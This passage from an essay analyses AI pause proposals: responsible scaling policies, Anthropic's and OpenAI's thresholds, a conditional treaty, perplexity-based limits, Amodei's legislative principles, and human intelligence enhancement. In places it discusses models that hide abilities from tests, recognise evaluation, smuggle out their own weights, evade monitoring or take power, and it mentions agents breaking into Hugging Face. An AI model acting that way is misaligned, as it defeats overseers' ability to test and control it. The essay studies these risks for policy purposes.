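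METR gives biological weapons as an example. The developer tests whether its model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work. If it could, the developer needs restrictions reliable enough that no user can get that help, and security strong enough that nobody can steal the weights and remove the restrictions. It must not deploy the model, even to its own staff, until the restrictions are in place. If its security falls short, it must protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with the same ability. Once it has both, it can go on selling the model, which may also be very useful in medicine.

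Another example is a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to whatever it encountered. Strong security is again the main safeguard, partly because the model might try to smuggle out its own weights.

For the most extreme abilities, METR did not claim to know of an adequate safeguard. If AI could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly lead to AI that could, protection might require basic scientific advances that take a long and unpredictable time. METR wrote that a policy might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause. A strict responsible scaling policy therefore contains something like a halt, though it binds only one developer and starts only when test results trigger it.

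### The case for it in 2023

METR expected people who disagreed about the danger to support the same policy. Those who wanted a moratorium would get one if the tests found dangerous abilities, and those who thought it too early to worry could keep building if the tests found none. METR added that this works only if the tests are accurate enough.

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger argued for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) to people campaigning for a pause. He worked at Anthropic, had helped draft its RSP, and had earlier spent three years at MIRI. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what should end it, and should ask for RSPs to include that condition. He thought a call for a pause without such a condition was too vague for a government to act on.

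Hubinger's other reasons were political. Companies and governments give up future gains more readily than present ones, so it is easier to get strict rules for models that don't exist yet. If four-fifths of companies make voluntary commitments and the rest carry on without them, governments have an obvious case for forcing the rest to comply. He thought even someone who wants a complete stop would do best to ask for thresholds that are practically impossible to pass.

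METR credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with much of the thinking behind the policies, and thanks Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for helping to present them. In October 2023 Christiano guessed that a very good policy, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold. He also wrote that a lasting, well-enforced global pause would cut it significantly further if the world were united enough to have one. Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him, but he supported the policies as a compromise with people who saw less danger.

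Neither man offered the policies as a replacement for regulation. METR revised its page that month because readers worried that it gave this impression. The revised page states that METR does not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

How much such a policy reduces the risk depends on three probabilities. Let d be the chance that tests reveal a danger in time, c the chance that every developer who should then act does so, and w the chance that the safeguards the policy accepts really work. If r0 is the risk without the policy, the remaining risk is:

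r0 × (1 − d × c × w)

If each of the three is at 90 per cent, the policy removes about 73 per cent of the risk. A tenfold reduction would require about 96.5 per cent for each, and pessimists doubt that any of them is close to that.

### Whether the tests would find the danger

Hubinger distinguished capability evaluations from safety evaluations. A capability evaluation asks whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to another computer. He thought developers could make these tests reliable with careful engineering, because training a model directly on the task makes it harder for the model to hide what it can do. A safety evaluation asks whether the model would try. He admitted that nobody knew how to make such a test reliable. His plan therefore relied on capability evaluations for as long as possible, since a model that cannot take power is safe in that respect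 whatever its goals are.

This is a good answer to MIRI's warning that a capable system would recognise a test and behave well until it was over, but only while models remain too weak to take power. After that, safety depends on what the system would choose to do, which developers cannot reliably test. In OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects models to get better at noticing when someone is evaluating or training them, and expects the main methods of auditing alignment to become less effective.

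Developers can also miss an ability because they did not test for it. Hubinger thought this would matter little, since dangerous abilities should increase together and detecting any one of them could warn of the rest. The events of 2026 count somewhat against this view. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while leading models were still poor at open-ended research, so a test of research ability alone would have given no warning. Pachocki does not know what abilities the next models will have, and writes that "we may not be testing for them today".

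Even a good test may come late, because developers often discover what a model can do only after building it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. METR proposes looking for early warning signs and setting the limit below the point of real danger. But a limit set far below that point will stop harmless work, and METR acknowledged that researchers might never find tests that catch the warning signs without constant false alarms.

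### Whether anyone knows a sufficient safeguard

If the tests correctly show that a model could take power, the developer needs a safeguard against a system that may be trying to defeat it, and pessimists think nobody knows of one. Hubinger did not claim that anyone does. He wanted every policy to have "an explicitly empty hole" where the requirements for such models should be, which researchers would fill later with tests based on a deep understanding of a model's internals. If interpretability research had not advanced far enough when the models arrived, developers would have to stop scaling and put their resources into that research.

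A pause that lifts only on proof of safety comes close to what pessimists want, since no present method could supply that proof. But they doubt that the requirement would hold under pressure. A company that had spent billions of dollars reaching the threshold for a pause would be tempted to accept a weaker proof, and it would be dangerous to release the system to show that the proof was wrong.

Companies were also slow to write the stricter rules. At the start of 2025, a reader revisiting Hubinger's post noted that even Anthropic had not yet added requirements for ASL-4, a higher danger level in its policy. A missing requirement blocks development only if the policy says that work must stop without it. Otherwise the company can write the requirement after it has reached that level and has a finished model ready to release.

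### Whether developers can judge themselves

Siméon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, objected in 2023 that responsible scaling policies left out an early step of ordinary risk management, stating how much risk is acceptable. Regulators can ask a nuclear plant's operator to show that the yearly chance of a serious accident is below a certain figure. A scaling policy typically names an ability and a safeguard, and the company decides whether the safeguard is good enough.

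METR replies that a good policy makes the company accountable. Outsiders should be able to check whether the company keeps its commitments and to criticise the policy, and the company should not change the rules hastily or in secret. METR hoped that outsiders would compare companies' policies and press for better ones. But a company that expects to fall behind its competitors may prefer the embarrassment of public criticism. METR itself expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI".

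The problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. If five companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping when their policies require it, the chance that all five stop is 59 per cent.

### Whether the policies make continuing look responsible

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture wrote in October 2023 that the policies could do harm even if companies followed them. Campos and Soares shared this worry. The phrase "responsible scaling" implies that somebody knows how to scale responsibly, and an official who hears that the leading companies all have such policies may conclude that the problem is under control. Leahy and Alfour's essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accused people in AI safety of publicly supporting milder measures even though they wanted development to stop.

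That accusation does not fit Karnofsky and Christiano very well, because both said publicly that month that they would prefer a worldwide pause if one were available. The worry about officials is more persuasive, because if readers who followed the field closely could mistake METR's proposal for a substitute for regulation, busy politicians could too. The claim that the policies prevented a moratorium is much harder to support, since no major government was close to adopting one in 2023.

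### Anthropic's promise

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first developer to adopt a responsible scaling policy. The company promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped alone, careless developers could set the pace of AI development. The new policy separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It also relies on public risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work.

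METR had foreseen this problem in 2023 and suggested an exception. A developer could keep scaling if it thought its rivals' work created unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was "no longer safe". This admission would hurt the developer, and it would alert governments when they most needed to act. Anthropic's revised rule instead makes the ordinary duty to pause depend on competition, so Anthropic has no such duty if it is behind its rivals.

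The revision supports the critics who said that a company would not bind itself for long. It also supports part of Anthropic's defence, because a policy that sets out when the company will continue is more useful to governments than a promise it does not expect to keep. The reader who returned to Hubinger's post in 2025 had similarly concluded that voluntary policies were reasonable as long as companies were open about when they would go ahead without adequate safety, but that only policies backed by regulation, probably international, could be "pauses done right". Hubinger replied that government action was already the second step of his plan.

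Anthropic has since been careful not to promise the restraint it calls for. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### OpenAI's threshold

GPT-6 Astra is a better test of what happens when a model crosses a threshold its developer set in advance. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to halt further development once a model reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability, until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level.

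On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level, and it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stronger controls. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and began a limited release on 3 September. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

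Defenders of conditional pauses can fairly claim part of this as a success. OpenAI had identified the danger in advance and announced it when it appeared, even though the announcement invited regulation. It then held back work and restricted the product. A company with no such rule might have released the model sooner and with weaker protection.

But OpenAI itself wrote the rule, judged Astra against it and decided that the new safeguards were sufficient. Restrictions on customers also do not affect what models do inside the company. On 20 September, 17 days after the release began, a training run failed to stop automatically, so some of the company's internal safeguards were still inadequate after it had allowed frontier training to resume.

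Astra's threshold was also one of the easier ones, because OpenAI's own staff and software control who uses the model, which lets the company block dangerous requests and watch for misuse. Nobody has yet had to apply a policy to a system capable of taking power, where the safeguard would need to work against the system itself.

### A treaty with a trigger

Several proposals would take the decision away from the company. The most similar to a halt is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers would need strict oversight to train models with more than a certain amount of computation. Auditors would examine the models, the security of their weights and how the company was run. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) could pause development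 if it judged the risks unacceptable.

Unlike MIRI's treaty, this one lets frontier training continue until the institutes find too much danger. Governments that think the danger is remote could sign it more easily because they would expect to give up little or nothing. Hubinger made the same argument about companies.

Like any late pause, a conditional pause would be harder to carry out. A country whose newest model had crossed the threshold might dispute the test results. If it refused to stop, the other members would need the same threats as under a halt, with less time to use them. They would also need to find its chips and training runs, because the institutes cannot audit a project they don't know about.

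### Pachocki's thresholds

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they have reached a stated safety milestone. Further limits would follow. The proposal would apply to the whole industry but is not a law. In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he had judged that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

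He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or word fragment) in a large body of text it has not seen. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI uses its own internal code as the text. The last column of the table converts each score into the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token.

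| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

The main advantage of limiting perplexity rather than computation is that perplexity measures the result of training. Better algorithms, which make a fixed limit on FLOP less effective, would also lower a model's perplexity and bring it closer to Pachocki's limit. A researcher at METR, speaking for himself, made this point in a comment that thezvi quotes. The disadvantage is that inspectors need the model to measure its perplexity, whereas they can count chips from outside a company.

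Pachocki concedes that the score misses improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching models to reason step by step. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's scores look better. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in four. If the first treats the word as one token, it scores ln 4, or 1.39. If the second splits the word into two equally predictable tokens, it scores 0.69 on each, although the two models predict equally well. Microsoft's AI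 chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes, which would remove this difference. Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for one of its models, using OpenAI's text and tokens.

Some text is impossible to predict, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, and two-thirds if it were 0.65. Pachocki expects small changes near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so a limit that looks cautious could take effect too late.

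The proposal is vaguest about safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. His example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says the first requirement should concern monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

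A pessimist would welcome better monitoring but not accept it as a solution. If developers see that a system is planning to deceive them, they can stop it, but they won't have learned how to build one that doesn't. OpenAI partly agrees that alignment is not enough, and wants to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

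### Amodei's principles for legislation

Amodei's essay of 30 November asks for laws. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
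- The government, or outsiders it approved, would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, officials could block its release, training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access close to an employee's.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
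- Models that reached a certain level of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If they didn't, officials could block training or deployment.

The last principle is a responsible scaling policy with legal force. A company would still need a safeguard for each level of ability, but it could no longer exempt itself from this requirement because a rival was ahead. Amodei also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules than the federal ones, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they follow the rules.

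The waiting period would slow research most when a new model was much better than the last. Suppose that a new model makes research k times as fast as the old one does. If a company has to use the old model for W months, the working time it loses is:

W × (1 − 1/k)

A 90-day wait sets the company back about a month and a half if the new model doubles the speed of research, and half a month if it speeds up research by only a fifth. The loss never exceeds three months per model, however good the model is. But if AI systems could otherwise design their successors within weeks, the wait would limit them to four to six successors a year.

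A company might try to avoid the wait by dividing a large improvement into many small ones, so the law would have to count their combined effect.

thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but expects companies to game them. He points out that Anthropic already has one document for SB 53, a Californian safety law, and keeps its responsible scaling policy separately. He takes this as a sign that companies will file one report to satisfy the law and write another for their real decisions. He asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough.

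He objects to compulsory testing because the leading companies already test their models and admit outside testers, so a law that only required tests would change little. The important question is what happens after a bad result, and he wants Anthropic to explain how the rule would get "teeth". In principle, the power to block a model would provide them, but an official would have to use that power against a rich company on disputed evidence.

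He also praises Anthropic and OpenAI for promising to admit embedded evaluators, but finds that neither has given them all the access an employee has. The companies have trade secrets to protect. Legislators could compel access, but they would need evaluators whom the competing companies trusted with those secrets.

Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's first essay on pacing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees that competition for profit makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and he notes that Amodei's own company was winning the race. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a passage that thezvi quotes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But Amodei is still proposing the rules that his company would have to follow, and legislators who copied them without other advice would leave the problem of self-regulation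 partly in place.

### Which objections a law would answer

A law can stop a company from dropping an inconvenient promise and can also bind its domestic rivals. A treaty can bind foreign rivals too, if governments enforce it. Either can also give the final judgement to someone who does not profit from the answer. In the formula, legal force mainly raises c, the chance that developers act when they should.

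It does much less for d and w. Officials with good access might run better tests than a company would choose to, but they could not recognise a dangerous ability that no scientist had thought of, or tell whether a system that knew it was being observed was behaving sincerely. Parliament or Congress cannot discover a sufficient safeguard by requiring one. Official approval would also make continued development look more responsible than any company policy does, which is helpful if the approval is reliable but dangerous otherwise.

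The table compares a voluntary policy with a binding one, using invented figures. Both the moderate and the strong pessimist think a law would raise c from 50 to 95 per cent. The moderate puts d and w at 90 per cent each. The strong pessimist puts d, the chance that tests reveal the danger in time, at 50 per cent, and w, the chance that the accepted safeguards work, at 10 per cent. The figures for a halt are those used earlier for the risk after a successful attempt.

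| Remaining risk of catastrophe | Moderate | Strong pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 10% | 95% |
| Voluntary policy | 6% | 93% |
| Binding policy | 2.3% | 90% |
| Successful halt | 5% | 40% |

On these figures, the moderate should prefer a binding conditional pause even to a successful halt, while the strong pessimist should consider the pause almost worthless. They agree about how much the law would change companies' behaviour but disagree about whether scientists know what to test for and what to require.

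The strong pessimist could raise w by supporting a stricter law that accepted no currently known safeguard for systems capable of taking power. Development would then stop at that threshold until someone had a better method. Hubinger recommends this to people who want a complete stop, and it would turn the conditional pause into a halt that starts later. The remaining dispute would be about whether the tests could show when a system had reached the threshold.

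AI may soon be able to automate AI research, an ability that METR said in 2023 might justify an indefinite pause. In autumn 2026 METR found some signs that Anthropic's research was moving toward automation, and Pachocki thinks AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Under Amodei's proposal, a model that could automate AI research would face a wait of 60 to 90 days unless officials extended the wait or blocked the model.

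## Human intelligence enhancement and the end of a halt

Unlike Amodei's waiting period, a halt has no set length. It ends when its exit conditions are met, so the governments that start one need to know what those conditions are and how researchers could meet them. Yudkowsky and Soares hope biotechnology will produce people intelligent enough to meet them.

### What could end a halt

MIRI's draft agreement leaves open the conditions for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might require a successful record in alignment research and agreement on which methods work, as well as strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the first superintelligence. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Every extra condition would probably lengthen the halt, and some have little to do with whether a superintelligence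 would kill people.

Scientific understanding is the most demanding condition for ending a halt. Researchers would have to explain how a system gets its goals, well enough to predict what it will do when it is far more capable. But they could agree on a theory and still be wrong, and people who disagree about the danger would also disagree about how much understanding is enough.

Governments could instead ask for a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. An international body would accept or reject each case, so the halt would end one system at a time. The LessWrong critic who told MIRI that its treaty has no good exit plan would accept a case based on containing a system rather than aligning it. Such cases could allow slightly stronger models quite soon, but they would not allow superintelligence, which pessimists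 expect to defeat any containment.

A defender of the treaty replied that it creates a body that can change the rules, and that the people running this body will be better placed to judge safety cases once researchers produce credible ones. The critic answered that case-by-case approval by such a body would be much the same as the scheme the critic already favours. They therefore disagree mainly about what to do until a halt ends. The critic wants researchers to study the strongest models they can contain, while MIRI would keep models near today's level. The critic is right that a treaty can grant the power to lift a halt without providing a plan to produce the knowledge that would justify lifting it.

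### Why MIRI wants smarter researchers

Smarter researchers might reach the scientific understanding that MIRI wants and recognise when they had it, though their intelligence alone would not be grounds for ending a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who often felt sure that they could make gold. They think people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own wishful thinking and be confident only when they were right. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, so it is possible, though rare, to reach a correct theory this way. Yudkowsky and Soares consider enhancement the most promising of several ways to use a halt, but very uncertain.

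Officials would still have to decide whether to believe the enhanced researchers, just as they would with AI systems that did alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that modestly smarter people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, so others could understand and judge them more easily than they could AI systems. Officials could also test the researchers' judgement beforehand by comparing how confident they were about problems in other fields with how often they were right.

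### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the American company Nucleus offers this for IQ and hundreds of health conditions for a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF.

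The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is roughly:

15 × √(v / 2) × e(n)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average of 100, and v is the share of IQ differences between people that the score predicts. The formula halves v because embryos with the same parents have about half the genetic variance of the population. e(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average, which is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

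The gain from embryo selection rises slowly with the number of embryos, because another embryo helps only if it scores higher than all the earlier ones. The tenth embryo has a one in ten chance of doing that and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance, and the improvement is usually small.

Published estimates differ mainly because they assume different values of v. In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom calculated that selecting from ten embryos could add at most 11.5 points. Gwern extended their work in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* and lowered the maximum to 9. According to Mother Jones, Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selecting from five embryos with the scores then available would add 2.5 points. *How to Make Superbabies* (Denecke and Korpan, 2025) estimates a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos and 10.5 from a hundred. The table uses the formula to fill in figures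 missing from these sources.

| Estimate | Share of IQ differences predicted | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, maximum | 50% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| Gwern, maximum | 33% | 3.4 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| Denecke and Korpan | 16% | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 |

Scores have improved since 2019 as researchers have collected more genomes. But they usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, partly because they also reflect the effects of upbringing. The psychologist Sophie von Stumm told Mother Jones that the gain is "very minimal" and that choosing embryos to get clever children is still "pretty impossible".

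A gain of 6 IQ points would make a child of average parents about three and a half times as likely to score above 145. That would increase the number of people as able as today's good researchers, but MIRI wants people more able than almost anyone who has ever lived.

### Editing embryos and making eggs from stem cells

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked at MIRI for seven years and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to solve alignment. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to make the case for editing embryos. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he sets a target of intelligence seven standard deviations above average. This would be an IQ of about 205, which one person in a trillion would reach by chance.

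Gene editing could in theory get much closer to this than selection, because it changes variants directly instead of relying on chance combinations. Denecke and Korpan estimate that 500 edits would add about 50 IQ points, whereas choosing the best of 500 embryos would add about 12. But injecting editing molecules into a newly fertilised egg allows only about five edits before the cells divide. To make hundreds, scientists would have to edit stem cells in a dish, check the results, grow copies and repeat. They would then have to turn an edited cell into an embryo, but stem cells lose the ability to become one soon after scientists take them from an embryo. Denecke and Korpan hope a 2023 method can restore this ability, but when they wrote, they did not know how well it would work in primates.

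Another route is to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A clinic could then create thousands of embryos from a couple's skin or blood cells. With a score like Denecke and Korpan's, though, the formula gives a gain of only about 14 points for the best of a thousand embryos. Scientists would gain more by choosing the best cells, making new eggs and sperm from them, combining these, and repeating the process for several generations in the laboratory before anyone was born.

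Benson-Tilsen thinks one version of this could raise the polygenic score by ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. He assumes that the score predicts about a ninth of the differences in IQ, so IQ would rise by a third as many standard deviations (√(1/9) = 1/3), which is 3.3, or 50 points. By the same arithmetic, reaching his target from an average starting point would require raising the score by 21 standard deviations, or by 12 if it predicted a third of the differences.

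He thinks the main obstacle is giving a laboratory-made cell the right pattern of the chemical marks that control which genes it uses. A healthy embryo needs that pattern, and nobody yet knows how to produce it reliably.

The law is another obstacle. Mother Jones reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia and China all prohibit editing embryos for reproduction, though Chinese regulations issued in 2025 may open the way to it. Preventive, which started in 2025 with $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman, says it aims only to prevent disease. Denecke and Korpan's company, Bootstrap Bio, was openly interested in enhancing intelligence but has closed for lack of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 to all kinds of human enhancement, according to Benson-Tilsen's *SFF's HSEE grant round;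 human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026).

### Methods for people already born

In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), Denecke and Korpan proposed a faster route, editing the brain cells of living adults. Benson-Tilsen's most optimistic estimate of the gain is two or three standard deviations. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, and many brain cells would not receive the edits. Scientists are also a long way from changing hundreds of variants throughout a brain. In 2025 doctors treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a therapy designed for him alone, but it had to correct only two DNA base pairs, in his liver.

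Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes to record signals from neurons and send signals back. Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would make anyone much better at hard thinking, because nobody knows what the computer should do with the signals. He is more interested in adding connections between distant parts of one brain, or between two people's brains. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that a large effect would need more than a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

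Brain emulation would mean scanning a person's brain and running a simulation of it on a computer. Scientists know little about the processes in neurons that take more than about five seconds, and Benson-Tilsen thinks thought depends on them. He also considers emulation the most dangerous method, because a partial success could be a major advance towards superintelligence, and programmers filling in missing details might produce a mind with distorted values. A commenter in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* nevertheless thinks emulation is the method most likely to work, arguing that genetics is too slow and that computer hardware able to make a brain much cleverer would itself amount to a superintelligence. A halt that allowed research on emulation or advanced interfaces might therefore fail to prevent superintelligence.

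The same commenter asks how somebody with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Enhanced researchers would have to design a safe superintelligence before any other existed, rather than outwit a hostile one. This would still be very hard, but they would have no opponent.

### When enhanced researchers would be ready

If scientists could safely produce much smarter children ten years from now, which is an optimistic assumption, the first would be born in the late 2030s and reach adulthood in the late 2050s. Yudkowsky and Soares think these adults would then need "a significant number of years or decades" to work on alignment. A halt that relied on them would therefore have to last about 35 to 50 years. AI designed for biology might speed up the research, but the children would still take about two decades to grow up.

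The forecasts that MIRI cites for the automation of AI research have medians between 2028 and 2033, long before any of these children would finish school. Benson-Tilsen accepts in his *FAQ* on this problem that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AI that could take over the world arrives within 15 years, but he thinks forecasters are too confident that it will. He argues that today's models mostly reproduce skills from human data and have little ability to form new ideas. Mother Jones reports that he puts the chance of an AI that sees people as an obstacle at only about 20 per cent by 2050. AI agents' failures at open-ended research in 2026 fit his view, but the new mathematics that OpenAI's models produced the same year is hard to explain as copying.

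He also argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AI will probably come first. If dangerous AI has a constant chance h of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. Having enhanced researchers ready to prevent the catastrophe in year 40 instead of year 50 therefore lowers the risk by:

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

Benson-Tilsen calculates this for yearly chances of 5 and 10 per cent. The table adds a lower and a higher one.

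| Yearly chance of dangerous AI | Even odds of arrival within | Chance that it has not arrived by year 40 | Benefit of being ready ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 67% | 6.4 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 13% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 1 point |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

The calculation assumes that dangerous AI always causes a catastrophe if it arrives first, and that enhanced researchers always prevent one if they are ready in time. If only one in ten such arrivals caused a catastrophe, the benefit would be a tenth as large. The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance of dangerous AI arriving stays the same for decades, which makes a late arrival more likely than many forecasters would accept.

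The table also shows how much enhancement depends on a halt. If a halt lowered the yearly chance from 10 to 1 per cent, the chance of reaching year 40 would rise from 1.5 to 67 per cent, and getting the researchers ten years sooner would be worth more than six times as much. Genetic methods therefore depend on a halt unless AI is slow to arrive. Methods for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen expects them to take decades too. Each experiment could last months or years, and scientists cannot use animals to test whether a treatment improves people's abstract thought. Benson-Tilsen would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but none exists.

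A halt that lasts until enhanced researchers are available would suit the strong pessimist far better than the moderate. If only people now alive count, the moderate could accept a delay of no more than about seven years. Such a long halt would also be harder to enforce. If ten countries each had a 0.1 per cent chance a year of secretly building superintelligence, the chance that none succeeded would be 82 per cent over twenty years and 67 per cent over forty.

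### Whether enhancement could replace the campaign for a halt

Someone who thinks governments will never agree to a halt might prefer to fund enhancement. Benson-Tilsen comes close to this position. In 2024 he called creating much cleverer people "the only way forward for humanity", and in his *FAQ* he asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to speed up enhancement.

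That argument is about where one more person would help most, and he does not want campaigners to give up. The *FAQ* calls work towards a pause "a top priority". In *New cause area* (2026), he says that a pause comes first, "but in the long run, you still need an out!", meaning a lasting way to escape the danger. He compares a pause without one to bailing out a boat while nobody repairs the hull. In reply to a reader of his post about the grants, he said he was counting on both slow AI progress and a pause.

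Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because even people cleverer than Einstein could not solve alignment under the pressure of an AI race. They add that people who dislike enhancement can still support a halt and argue about enhancement afterwards.

A low chance of a treaty is a poor reason to switch to genetic enhancement, because the enhanced children would need time to grow up, which the treaty was supposed to provide. Replacing the treaty campaign with enhancement research makes sense only for someone who also expects AI to take several decades without a halt. The two efforts hardly compete, because they mostly need different people and a few million dollars a year would make a noticeable difference to enhancement research.

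### Safety, inequality and coercion

An edit made in an embryo reaches every cell in the body, including the eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants can inherit a mistake. Even an accurate edit can do harm. Denecke and Korpan acknowledge that some variants linked to a higher risk of autoimmune disease also protected people against plagues. Benson-Tilsen adds that if a simple genetic change made people cleverer with no drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. He answers in part that some old drawbacks no longer matter, since people with enough food can easily supply a brain that uses more energy.

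Supporters can also point out that the variants they would choose already exist in healthy people. This makes small gains less worrying, but nobody has lived with the combination that Benson-Tilsen's target would require. Denecke and Korpan want the first enhanced generation to stay mostly within the range of natural human variation. That limit would lower the risk to the children, but it might also prevent enhancement from producing the researchers MIRI hopes for.

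If enhancement were expensive, rich families would get it first, and a small group could gain a lasting advantage. Partly for this reason, Benson-Tilsen wants it to be widely available. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that a technology confined to a few people helps a minority escape society's rules, and that wide access would help the majority enforce them. He also wants many people to be enhanced because wisdom and good character are harder to select for than IQ, so some of those people would have to have these traits by chance. But making the technology cheap and acceptable to the public would take time, so a halt would have to last longer.

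Supporters distinguish enhancement from twentieth-century eugenics, in which American authorities forcibly sterilised people and Nazi Germany murdered millions. They say parents would now choose freely. A halt could weaken that distinction. If governments believed that humanity's future depended on a group of exceptionally clever children, they would have a strong reason to encourage the births and to steer the children into alignment research. The children could not have consented to that role, and some would want to do something else.

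Enhanced people might also seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares think this danger is manageable if the people start out visibly kind, become smarter only gradually and work in a well-designed institution. The first safeguard suits adults better than embryos, because nobody can observe an embryo's character.

### Whether cleverer people would speed up AI

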